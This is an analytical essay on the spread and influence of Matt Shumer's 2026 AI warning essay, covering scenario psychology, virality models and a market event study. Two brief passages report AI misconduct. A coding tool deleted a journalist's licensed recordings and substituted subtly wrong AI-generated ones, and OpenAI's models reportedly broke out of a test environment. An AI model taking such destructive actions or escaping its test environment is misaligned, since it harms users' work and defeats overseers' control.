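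That last remark presents a forecast as a report. The account of what happened on Monday is about one programmer, and it only indirectly supports the prediction that everyone else is next.

Shumer doesn't name the app, show the code or say how often the AI failed. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype" and contrasted it with the experience of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Anthropic's coding tool sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. The tool once deleted recordings of English speech sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Marcus also mentions a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR tested tools from early 2025, a year older than Shumer's, so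 its result is weak evidence about his speed, but it is still a good reason to want more than a user's own impression.

Marcus does agree with the basic point that something had changed and that users could leave the newest systems to work alone for longer. A skilled programmer he knows said the essay sometimes matched his own experience.

Shumer's evidence from other professions is thinner. The managing partner of a large law firm told him that AI was like having a team of associates available instantly. Such partners had contacted Shumer for advice because they were already impressed, and lawyers who tried the tools and gave up had little reason to write to him. He mentions one doubter, a lawyer friend who "keeps finding reasons it won't work", but doesn't give the reasons.

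Shumer writes that anyone who still thinks AI is hitting a wall hasn't used the current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is relying on experience from 2024. This list leaves out people who use the latest models every day and still disagree. Many people in early 2026 had probably tried only old or free versions, so the point was useful advice, but it also lets Shumer dismiss any objection without considering it.

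### The appeal to measured trends

According to a GitHub user's summary (SeanZoR, 2026), Shumer cites METR's measurements of AI's time horizon in the unabridged version of *Something Big Is Happening*. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It had grown from about ten minutes to nearly five hours in roughly a year. Shumer gives a doubling time of seven months, perhaps shortening to four, and projects that AI will work alone for days within a year, for weeks within two and on month-long projects within three.

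His arithmetic is roughly right. At one doubling every seven months, five hours becomes 16 hours (about two working days) after one year, 54 hours (about seven working days) after two and 177 hours (about a working month) after three. At the faster rate, it reaches a working month well before the end of the second year.

He doesn't explain what the five hours measures. Marcus points out that the tasks are about coding, and that METR counts a system as managing a given task length if it succeeds half the time. The hours are how long a person would need to do the task. An AI might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes, so a longer time horizon doesn't mean that the AI has worked unattended for longer.

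A 50% success rate is not as bad as it sounds if someone can easily tell the successes from the failures. A programmer with a reliable automatic test can run the AI three times and keep a version that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time. No such test exists for a legal brief, so a lawyer with three drafts has to read all three.

Shumer's other evidence comes from AI companies. He cites OpenAI's statement that early versions of its GPT-5.3-Codex model helped debug the model's own training, and Amodei's estimate that AI would be building its successors autonomously within one or two years. Pavón replies that programmers have used software to build software since the first compilers, and that the important question is whether each gain produces further gains. Shumer also writes that Amodei has predicted AI "will eliminate" half of entry-level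 white-collar jobs within one to five years. When Amodei made that prediction to the news site Axios in May 2025, he said AI *could* do so.

### From software to all office work

Shumer expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and analysts to go through what programmers went through. He argues that AI companies worked on code first because AI that writes code can help build better AI, and that they are now "moving on to everything else". In the *New York* interview he illustrated the lag with invented numbers: a model at level 50 in coding might be at level 20 in law, and its successor at 100 and 50. The unabridged essay says that people building AI expect the change in one to five years, some of them in less, and that he thinks "less" is more likely. Taken literally, that means before February 2027. *Fortune*'s version changed the sentence to "I see more disruption, and soon", which is too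 vague to be proved wrong.

The best criticism of this step comes from *Fortune*'s own AI editor, Kahn (2026), who argues in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* that coding came first instead because computers can check code. Bad code fails to run or fails its tests, so a company can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it for each success without paying a person to mark the answers. "There are no compilers for law," Kahn writes, and no quick test of a treatment plan or a marketing campaign. If he is right, other professions won't follow as soon as the companies turn to them, as Shumer's explanation implies, but only after someone finds a way to mark the work.

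Kahn admits that the evidence is mixed. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the best models of late 2025 already matched human experts across many occupations. But the experts who graded the work agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Kahn infers that automatic checks might be wrong in a third of cases and that companies would ship poor work. That inference goes too far, because GDPval's graders compared an AI's work with a professional's, and they can easily disagree when both are good. The automatic grader also agreed with the experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

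Kahn's point about large organisations is stronger. Many of the keenest users of coding agents work alone or at young companies, whereas a bank has old systems, data that it can't easily connect to an AI, and regulators who want a record of each decision. Mistakes also become harder to catch as they become rarer, because human reviewers stop looking carefully. Kahn had predicted in a book that AI would transform office work by 2029, so he disagrees with Shumer about how quickly full automation will come.

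### The advice and the 20% defence

Much of Shumer's essay is advice. He tells readers to pay for the best model, practise with it for an hour a day, save money, be careful with debt and reconsider what they tell their children about careers. He says that anyone who keeps up the daily hour for six months will understand what is coming better than 99% of the people around them, but he gives no source for the figure.

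Advice like this probably makes a warning more effective. In a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues, students read leaflets about tetanus. Of those who also received a map to the clinic and a request to plan a visit, 28% got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who had only the leaflet. Pavón thinks the advice counts against Shumer, since an hour a day with a chatbot would be a laughable response to the upheaval he predicts. But people often take small precautions against disasters they can't prevent, and most of Shumer's suggestions are sensible even if he is wrong about the dates.

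Shumer defended himself similarly in Business Insider's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*, arguing that "even if there is a 20% chance" of it happening, people deserve to know and to have time to prepare. This is a good argument for issuing a warning, since homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely than that.

It is a weaker defence of the essay Shumer published, where he wrote that no work people do on a computer is "safe in the medium term" and began his closing statements with "I know". A reader who believes there is a 20% chance of losing a career might build up savings and learn to use AI tools, while one who believes the loss is certain might abandon a law degree. Shumer also didn't define "this", so nobody can say what the 20% refers to.

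### Why detailed stories feel likely

CitriniResearch's memo and *AI 2027* persuade differently, by telling detailed stories. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, because more things have to happen. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy.

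In their best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

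Some critics think the students understood the question differently, for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the results of another experiment, from 1982, in which Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each forecaster saw only one version, so they weren't comparing the two. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

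The forecast "US unemployment will pass 10% by 2028" likewise sounds more plausible once an author adds that AI replaces office workers, who stop spending, which ruins the firms that sold to them. Yet the longer claim can't be more likely than the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this mistake less often when they estimate a number of cases instead of a percentage. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. Readers of a scenario can similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures each event would happen.

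Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the result it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested the effect on buying. They told some householders about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. Later, 20% of the first group and 47% of the second subscribed.

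The effect depends on how easily people can picture the event. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. When Shumer invites readers to "think about what that means for your work", they can form a picture very easily because they already know their own jobs.

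### The case for writing scenarios

A reader who finds every step of a scenario reasonable can easily conclude that the whole scenario is likely, even when it isn't. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. If each step has a 90% chance, it is still only about 35%.

This calculation can mislead too, because the steps in a good scenario aren't independent. Suppose all ten depend on whether AI keeps improving quickly, which has a 75% chance. If it does, each step has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, 35%. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 45%. People who multiply their way to a tiny probability often forget to use each step's chance *given that the earlier steps have happened*.

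Unemployment could still reach 10% for some other reason even if CitriniResearch's chain of defaults stopped at the second step. The 11% is the chance of the whole sequence happening as described, so the chance of its outcome is at least that high.

Writing out the details also makes a prediction easier to test. Someone who predicts only that AI will cause mass unemployment can avoid saying who will buy the systems, how fast, and what will happen to the money saved. CitriniResearch had to answer all of these questions, which gave its critics specific claims to dispute. Within four days, the trading firm Citadel Securities had answered the memo on macroeconomic grounds (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Dates also help readers check a scenario against events. In 2021 Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, published an earlier year-by-year story, *What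 2026 Looks Like*, which readers have since gone through claim by claim.

The three forms in use differ in what they let a reader check:

| Form | Example | Why it persuades | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal letter | Shumer's essay | A candid acquaintance describes first-hand experience | The trends and forecasts he cites, but hardly any of the anecdotes |
| Memo from the future | CitriniResearch's memo | Events seem settled because the narrator looks back on them | Whether each cause would produce the next effect |
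| Dated chronicle | *AI 2027* | Dates and small details make it read like history | Each milestone, once its date arrives |

An author can also make a story less persuasive by telling a second one with a different ending. The psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had explained why one outcome might happen became less sure of it after explaining a different one. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

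## How an essay spreads from a post to the news

Shumer posted his essay on X on Tuesday, 10 February 2026, and by Thursday morning it had 73 million views. Persuasive writing explains only part of this, because most persuasive essays never reach a large audience.

### From X to television

The main events of the next ten days were:

- Wednesday, 11 February: The post had 40 million views and 18,000 reposts by the morning, according to Business Insider's *AI CEO warns AI's disruption will be 'much bigger' than COVID* (2026). At 9:22 a.m. Eastern time, *Fortune* published its shortened version, in which Shumer ends by asking readers to share it. The technology talk show TBPN interviewed him the same day, although its newsletter, TBPN's *AI Is Not Covid* (2026), argued that AI wouldn't sneak up on most people as the virus had.
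- Thursday, 12 February: *New York* magazine interviewed Shumer. *Fortune* published Kahn's criticism of the essay it had run the day before. In India, Padmanabhan (2026), in *If your job happens on a screen, AI is coming*, reported the warning for Business Today.
- Friday, 13 February: CNBC reported on its own interview with Shumer, who said he hadn't meant to scare people.
- Monday, 16 February: Fox News ran a column about the essay's impact.
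- Thursday, 19 February: Bloomberg Opinion ran a critical column by Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, which put the total at more than 80 million views.

The reported view counts are not fully consistent. A newsletter post, *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, gives "over 20 million" views after 24 hours, which is true but well below Business Insider's figure. On Thursday afternoon Kahn reported 55 million, fewer than the count *New York* gave for that morning. Some writers probably noted the number while drafting and published hours later. Kotova, in *The Most Important Year*, even dates the essay to 9 February. Whichever counts are used, most of the views came in the first two days. The total rose by about 33 million between Wednesday morning and Thursday morning, and by perhaps 10 million over the following week.

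Well-known investors and founders helped spread the essay early on. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, replied "Strongly agree", and David Haber of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz recommended its career advice. Mediaite reported that Matt Walsh, a host at the conservative Daily Wire, called the essay "a really good article", while a colleague mocked it as a sales pitch. The technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote in *Love It If We Made It* that seemingly his entire feed was people sharing the essay. Shumer told *New York* that friends well outside the technology industry had seen it going round their offices, according to a copy of the article on QOSHE.

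Much of the news coverage was about the essay's popularity. Mediaite covered the quarrel between its admirers and critics, and Kurtz (2026), in *AI out of control?*, wrote for Fox News about a single article "sending shock waves". Such stories are quick to report because a reporter can confirm a view count in seconds, whereas finding out whether AI will soon replace lawyers could take months and might not produce an answer. But readers of these stories also learn the essay's argument, often at length, with the view count as a reason to take it seriously.

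Criticism spread the essay too. On 20 February, *Fortune* followed Kahn's article with a second rebuttal, by Chilson and Frazier. Four days later, *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared CitriniResearch's memo with Shumer's essay "in both reach and tone". The rebuttals left *Fortune*'s readers better informed, but each article also introduced the essay to people who had missed it.

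The attention also changed Shumer's standing. In February, *New York* wrote that its readers probably didn't know his name. On 30 July, CBS News (2026) introduced him on its morning programme as a "CBS News contributor" and asked him about AI and the workforce. He probably wouldn't have been invited without the essay. Viewers who hadn't heard of him before would reasonably have taken the title as a sign of expertise.

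### What X counts as a view

Several accounts treated the number of views as the number of readers. According to a caption on Kahn's article, more than 50 million "people" had viewed the essay. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated 72 million views with more than a third of X's users. The podcaster Cal Fussman, who read the essay aloud on his show, said people had downloaded it more than 80 million times.

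According to X's *About view counts*, X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post anywhere on the platform, including in search results and on profiles. The author's own views count, and someone who sees the post on a computer and then on a phone adds two. X mentions no minimum viewing time. When it introduced the counts in December 2022, its owner, Elon Musk, added that he had "Meant to say impressions". Kapwing's *How to See Twitter View Count and What It Means* explains that an impression usually includes people who scroll past without stopping, whereas a view on other platforms usually requires a few seconds.

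Nobody outside X knows how many people read Shumer's essay, but the number could be far smaller than the view count. As an invented example, suppose each account saw the post three times on average, one account in ten opened the essay, and half of those people finished it. Eighty million views would then mean about 27 million accounts and 1.3 million readers, which would still be a remarkable audience for a 5,000-word essay. The view count also excludes people who read it in *Fortune*, on Shumer's own website or in an email from a colleague.

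Likes and reposts are better evidence of interest than views because they take some effort. At 33 million views, the post had 53,000 likes, or one for every 620 views. At 40 million views, it had one repost for every 2,200 views.

### The epidemic model

In a 2017 lecture called *Narrative Economics*, the economist Robert Shiller proposed that stories spread through a population much as diseases do. He borrowed a model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick had published in 1927, which divides people into three groups:

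- Susceptible (*S*): people who haven't heard the story.
- Infected (*I*): people who have heard it and are telling others.
- Recovered (*R*): people who have heard it but have stopped telling it.

If *S*, *I* and *R* are shares of the population, they change over time as follows:

- d*S*/d*t* = −*cSI*
- d*I*/d*t* = *cSI* − *rI*
- d*R*/d*t* = *rI*

The contagion rate, *c*, measures how easily the story passes from a teller to a new listener. The recovery rate, *r*, measures how quickly tellers lose interest. Dividing *c* by *r* gives the number of people each teller passes the story to at first, when nobody else has heard it.

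Suppose that number is 1.5. Ten tellers reach 15 people, who reach about 22, who reach about 34. As the story spreads, tellers increasingly meet people who already know it. Once a third of the population has heard it, each teller reaches only one new person on average, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. From then on the number of active tellers falls, though those who remain keep reaching new people for a while.

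If each teller passes the story to 1.5 people, the share of the population that eventually hears it, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−1.5*z*), where e^(−1.5*z*) is the chance that any one person never hears it. The solution is about 0.58, or 58% of people. If each teller passed it to 1.2 people instead, only 31% would hear it. If each passed it to one person or fewer, the story would die out after reaching a small number of people.

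This sensitivity is the most useful part of the model because it suggests how similar messages could reach audiences of very different sizes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares three people who resigned from AI companies with warnings about safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Polls that September found at least 71% of Americans opposed to having a data centre nearby. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive by then, which corresponds to a higher contagion rate in the model.

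That may partly explain Coxon, but it can't explain Shumer. His essay appeared in the same month as Sharma's resignation, when opinion on data centres was only beginning to turn, and drew about seventy times as many views in two days.

Shiller's model also assumes that people mix freely and that each person passes the story to about the same number of others, but on X one person may have twenty followers and another twenty million. A single television broadcast followed by a few days of conversation could also produce a curve that rises and falls like an epidemic, so the curve's shape doesn't show that a story spread like one.

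### Information cascades

An epidemic model doesn't explain why people believe what they pass on. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people can make a mistake by copying each other. In their model, people decide one after another. Each has a private signal, such as a hunch from personal experience, and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

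Imagine that people are deciding whether to believe an essay, and that each person's hunch is right two times in three:

1. Ann goes first and follows her hunch, because she has nothing else to go on.
2. Ben sees Ann's choice and can work out what her hunch was. If his own hunch agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carla sees both choices. If Ann and Ben disagree, their choices tell her nothing and she follows her own hunch, as Ann did. If they agree, she copies them *whatever her own hunch is*. An opposing hunch would only cancel out Ann's, and Ben's choice would still tip the balance, since he is more likely to have agreed with Ann than to have tossed a coin and landed on her side.

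Everyone after Carla copies too, because her choice reveals nothing about her own hunch and so the next person knows no more than she did. A million people may end up agreeing based only on what Ann and Ben thought.

The chance that Ann and Ben are both right is ⅔ × (⅔ + ⅓ × ½) = 5/9. The chance that they are both wrong is ⅓ × (⅓ + ⅔ × ½) = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with Carla. The group settles on the wrong answer with probability 2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%, which is hardly better than the 33% for one person deciding alone. If 101 people wrote down their hunches separately and took a vote, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

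Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how much people follow each other in a 2006 experiment with about 14,000 visitors to a music website. The visitors could download any of 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw no download counts, while the rest were split into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one of the eight groups and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but early luck mattered a great deal for those in between. Shumer's February 2026 essay might likewise have stayed obscure on X with different early luck.

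Unlike Bikhchandani's imaginary people, his readers could read the argument as well as see who had endorsed it, and some used their own judgement. Causey (2026), who recommended the essay in a newsletter, tries not to share viral posts without good reason to think they deserve "even more amplification". People also repost things to mock them. But many don't read what they share. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 75% of the shares of news links they studied on Facebook came from people who hadn't clicked the link.

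The cascade model may fit newsrooms better than individual readers. An editor who sees that *Fortune* and Business Insider have covered an essay has a good reason to cover it too, even without an opinion on whether AI can do legal work. A third editor then sees three outlets covering it, though perhaps only one of them made an independent judgement. Bikhchandani and his co-authors also noted that cascades are fragile, because a small amount of new public information can outweigh the little information that started them. Kahn's article might have had that effect, but it appeared after the essay had received most of its views.

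### Broadcasts and chains of friends

People say a post "went viral" whether it passed along a chain of friends or one celebrity shared it with many followers at once. In a 2016 study of about a billion shares on Twitter (now X), Sharad Goel, Ashton Anderson, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts distinguished the two using a measure they called "structural virality". They reconstructed who had passed each item to whom, then calculated the average number of steps between any two people in the resulting tree.

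If one person sends a link directly to 100 others, any two of those 100 are two steps apart, and the average across all pairs is just under 2. If the link passes down a single line of 101 people, the average is 34. Goel and colleagues found real examples of almost every mixture of these two patterns. But this average, called structural virality, was usually low, and it was little higher for the most popular items. Very popular items differed from others mainly in the size of their largest single broadcast.

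Shumer's numbers are consistent with that. If he had started by telling one person, and each person who heard had told 1.5 others, reaching 73 million would have taken 42 rounds of telling. To finish by Thursday morning, a new round would have had to begin about every 70 minutes, day and night, even if nobody heard the news twice. With a starting audience of 100,000, it would have taken about 14 rounds, or one every three to four hours. Friends telling friends could keep up that pace, but only because a broadcast had already reached the first 100,000 people.

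The repost counts support the same conclusion. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that the median American adult on Twitter had 25 followers. If ordinary users had spread the essay to their followers, each repost would have added a few dozen views, or a few hundred if the users were unusually popular. Shumer's post had about 2,200 views per repost on Wednesday, and almost the same ratio two days later, when Kotova counted 70 million views and 32,000 reposts. Sharma's resignation post had about 200 views per repost. Repeat views and posts quoting the essay account for some of Shumer's total, but large accounts or X itself must have supplied much of the rest.

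X itself influences which posts spread. Goel and colleagues used data from 2011 and 2012, when users mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. X now also recommends posts by strangers, and its software is more likely to show those already getting a response. The company had also recently encouraged long articles with a $1 million contest. TBPN's hosts (2026) thought Shumer's would have been a strong contender if he had posted it in time. Only X could say how many of the 80 million views came from its recommendations, and it hasn't published a figure.

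### Which emotions people pass on

In 2012 Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman published a study of why people share some articles and not others, using nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles from the autumn of 2008. About a fifth had made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Readers rated a sample of the articles for the emotions they aroused, and Berger and Milkman compared those ratings with the list, allowing for where each article had appeared on the website.

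They reported how the chance of making the list changed when an article scored one standard deviation above average, which puts it roughly in the top sixth:

| Quality of the article | Change in the chance of making the list |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical usefulness | +30% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Sadness | −16% |

Positive articles were shared more than negative ones overall. Berger and Milkman argue that people share when they are agitated or excited, and that sadness makes them less active. In one of their supporting experiments, people were more willing to share a story about an airline damaging a musician's guitar when the researchers had written it to cause more anger. Extra anger increased sharing about as much as three more hours as the lead story on the newspaper's home page.

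Shumer's essay fits this list well. It is alarming, it describes the new models with something like awe, and much of it is advice. Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was alarming too, but it gave office workers no practical advice. Siegler thought Shumer's essay succeeded because it was easy to digest, unlike a long essay that Amodei had recently published. These explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the essay had already spread. Thousands of people post alarming and useful things about AI every week, and most of those posts reach very few readers. *New York Times* readers who emailed articles to friends in 2008 may also have had different habits from X users in 2026.

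### Reach and accuracy

None of these mechanisms depends on whether an essay is right, so accurate warnings spread the same way as mistaken ones. Lichtenberg makes this point about Coxon using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people come across it. In their theory, the claim can be true or false.

There is some evidence that false stories spread faster than true ones. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 stories that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and found in 2018 that true ones took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Their result is a poor guide to Shumer's essay, because they studied stories that fact-checkers had already judged, and nobody could check in February 2026 whether most office work would be automated by 2031.

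The resignation posts are a better test of what a reader can learn from a view count. Coxon's warning got about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's, which was posted seven months earlier. The evidence changed in between, most obviously when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July. Several of Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic also publicly supported the account. But readers can examine the July incident and the colleagues' statements directly, and the hundred million views add no further evidence.

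## How essays have moved share prices

In 2026, shares moved sharply on the first trading day after each of two disruption essays, CitriniResearch's memo in February and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. It is hard to tell how much the essays contributed, because there was a lot of other news on both days that could also have affected prices. Share prices may still be better evidence of an essay's influence than view counts, because investors lose money when they act on a bad argument.

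### The memo from 2028

James van Geelen, who founded CitriniResearch, came to finance from medicine. Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in 25 years* that he worked as a paramedic while studying and co-founded one of Connecticut's first medical marijuana dispensaries. His co-author, Alap Shah, used to work for the investment firm Citadel and now runs the AI company Littlebird. Shah supplied the idea behind the memo, that AI might succeed and that its success might hurt shares. He told Bloomberg that he wanted to "galvanize folks a little bit" (reprinted in ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

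In the memo, which CitriniResearch called a scenario rather than a prediction, AI layoffs cut spending and lead to defaults on software companies' loans. AI agents shop around on behalf of consumers and drive down the fees of delivery apps, card networks and estate agents. By June 2028, even homeowners with excellent credit are starting to miss mortgage payments.

Many economic scenarios stop at the level of industries, but van Geelen and Shah named companies, some of them with their ticker symbols. Vlastelica and Ford list how far several of these companies' shares fell on Monday, 23 February:

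| Company | Its fate in the memo | Real fall on 23 February |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | New delivery apps take its drivers and customers | At least 6% |
| American Express | It loses card fees, and many of its customers lose their office jobs | At least 6% |
| Blackstone | A $5 billion loan it led, to the software company Zendesk, defaults | At least 6% |
| KKR | Its shares fall as investors worry about life insurers that hold software loans | At least 6% |
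| Mastercard and Visa | AI agents find ways to pay without card fees | At least 4% each |
| Apollo | Its shares drop 22% in two days after a rating agency turns negative on its life insurer | At least 4% |

In the memo, Mastercard's shares fall 9% after weak results in April 2027. The real shares lost at least 4% on the first trading day after the memo appeared. Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he wouldn't have made the memo free if he had expected shares to move, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*.

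### What else happened that Monday

The day's most famous casualty was IBM, which fell 13%, its worst day since 2000. Van Geelen and Shah hadn't mentioned IBM. But on Monday Anthropic wrote in a blog post that its Claude Code tool could help to modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Investors also had plenty of other news to consider:

- On Saturday President Trump had said that new temporary tariffs would be 15%, up from the 10% he announced on Friday after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. The European Parliament responded by pausing its approval of a trade deal, as Alarcon (2026), in *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*, reports.
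- A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in software had been pushing down the shares of cybersecurity companies. One of them, CrowdStrike, lost 9.8% on Monday.
- Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, warned investors to expect bankruptcies among software companies.
- A governor of the Federal Reserve, who had wanted lower interest rates in January, called a cut in March a "coin flip".
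- Snow and wind cancelled thousands of flights, and United Airlines lost 5.2%.
- The drug maker Novo Nordisk fell 16.4% after a disappointing trial.

Choe put tariffs first when explaining the market's fall. The analyst Adam Crisafulli thought worries about AI were the main reason for the morning's losses, according to CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*.

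The pattern of losses supports Crisafulli's view for the companies in the table. Tariffs tax imported goods, and card networks, delivery apps and private lenders import very little, so tariffs alone shouldn't have made these companies fall four to six times as far as the S&P 500.

The memo was not necessarily responsible, because investors had been selling this kind of company for weeks. Blue Owl, which the memo also names as a lender to Zendesk, lost 3.4% on Monday and was down 30.1% for the year. More than nine-tenths of the year's loss came before the memo. In earlier weeks shares had fallen after much smaller events, including a tiny former karaoke company's launch of an AI logistics service. Heath Terry, head of technology research at the bank Citi, told Bloomberg that investors had few strong convictions and that a doomsday scenario was enough to "shake some people out of their positions".

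On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, recovering about three-quarters of Monday's loss. IBM also made a substantial gain.

### From a price fall to a probability

If an essay does move the market, the size of the move gives a rough idea of how seriously investors took it. Suppose shares would be worth 38% less if CitriniResearch's scenario came true, and that investors now think it more likely than they did on Friday. The fall in the index should equal the extra probability multiplied by the loss:

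1% = extra probability × 38%

The extra probability is therefore 1 ÷ 38, or about 2.6 percentage points. An investor who gave the scenario a 2% chance on Friday would give it 4.6% on Monday evening.

This calculation assumes that nothing else moved prices. If tariffs caused half of the fall, the extra probability is 1.3 points, and if they caused all of it, the memo had no effect on the index. The 38% loss is a reasonable figure, although CitriniResearch measured it from an imagined peak of nearly 8,000 in October 2026. It puts the index at about 4,960 in June 2028. Investors normally expect shares to rise over two years, and 4,960 is about 39% below the level the index would reach by growing 7% a year. Measured instead from the index's actual close on the Friday before the memo, the loss is only 28%, which would make the extra probability about 3.5 points.

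A more serious limitation is that many different beliefs would produce the same fall. A 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of a mild downturn that would lower share prices by 10% also lowers the index by 1%. Investors may have decided that AI would reduce profits at some large companies without believing any of the claims about mortgages.

The losses of individual companies suggest that something like this happened. Even if the scenario would make DoorDash's shares worthless, making it 2.6 percentage points more likely should have cut their price by only 2.6%. The shares fell 6%, which would require investors to add at least six points to the chance of something that would ruin DoorDash, or more if the company would survive in some form. Investors could reasonably think that AI agents were more likely to take DoorDash's customers than to wreck the whole economy, since the first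 doesn't require a financial crisis. They may also have overreacted, or sold DoorDash for reasons unrelated to the memo.

A few weeks later, the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* asked finance professors a related question, which was whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many office workers. With answers weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Anil Kashyap, an economist at the centre, thought the memo had large organisations changing far faster than was plausible. The survey doesn't show that investors were wrong to sell, because people can be very doubtful about a scenario and still raise its probability by two or three percentage points.

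### How an event study works

Economists have a standard method for checking whether news affected a share, called an event study. It has four steps:

1. Take a period of ordinary trading before the event, often about 100 days, and measure how the share's daily return relates to the market's. This gives two numbers. Beta (β) is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is its average daily return when the market doesn't move.
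2. Use these numbers to predict the share's return on the day of the event.
3. Subtract the prediction from what actually happened. The difference is the abnormal return: *AR* = *R* − (*α* + *βM*), where *R* is the share's return and *M* is the market's.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the days being studied, and compare the total with the totals that occur by chance in ordinary periods.

Suppose a card company's share has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2. The S&P 500 fell 1.04% on 23 February, so the share's predicted fall is about 1.25%. If it fell 6%, its abnormal return is about −4.75%. If its daily abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 1.5%, this one is more than three times that size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result suggests that something unusual affected the company, but doesn't identify the cause.

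The choice of days to study, known as the event window, can decide the result. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how shares moved after two Chinese AI models appeared. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once outsiders had analysed the model and people had started using it. Nvidia then lost 17%. A study of only the first three days would have missed this. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, by contrast, investors reacted at once.

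A longer window would catch both reactions but would include more unrelated news. If daily abnormal returns are independent, the random variation in their total grows with the square root of the number of days. A ten-day window is therefore about three times as noisy as a one-day window, so an effect that stands out on Monday can be undetectable by the end of the following week.

Simultaneous news is harder to deal with. Subtracting the market's return removes the effect that tariffs had on shares in general, but not any extra harm they did to one company. Nor does it remove the effect of Anthropic's blog post on IBM. Taboga doesn't estimate how much of the falls the Chinese models caused, because companies were reporting earnings in both periods and the war between the United States and Iran flared up again in the second. He adds that the falls can't generally be treated even as upper limits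 on the damage, because good news may have hidden part of it.

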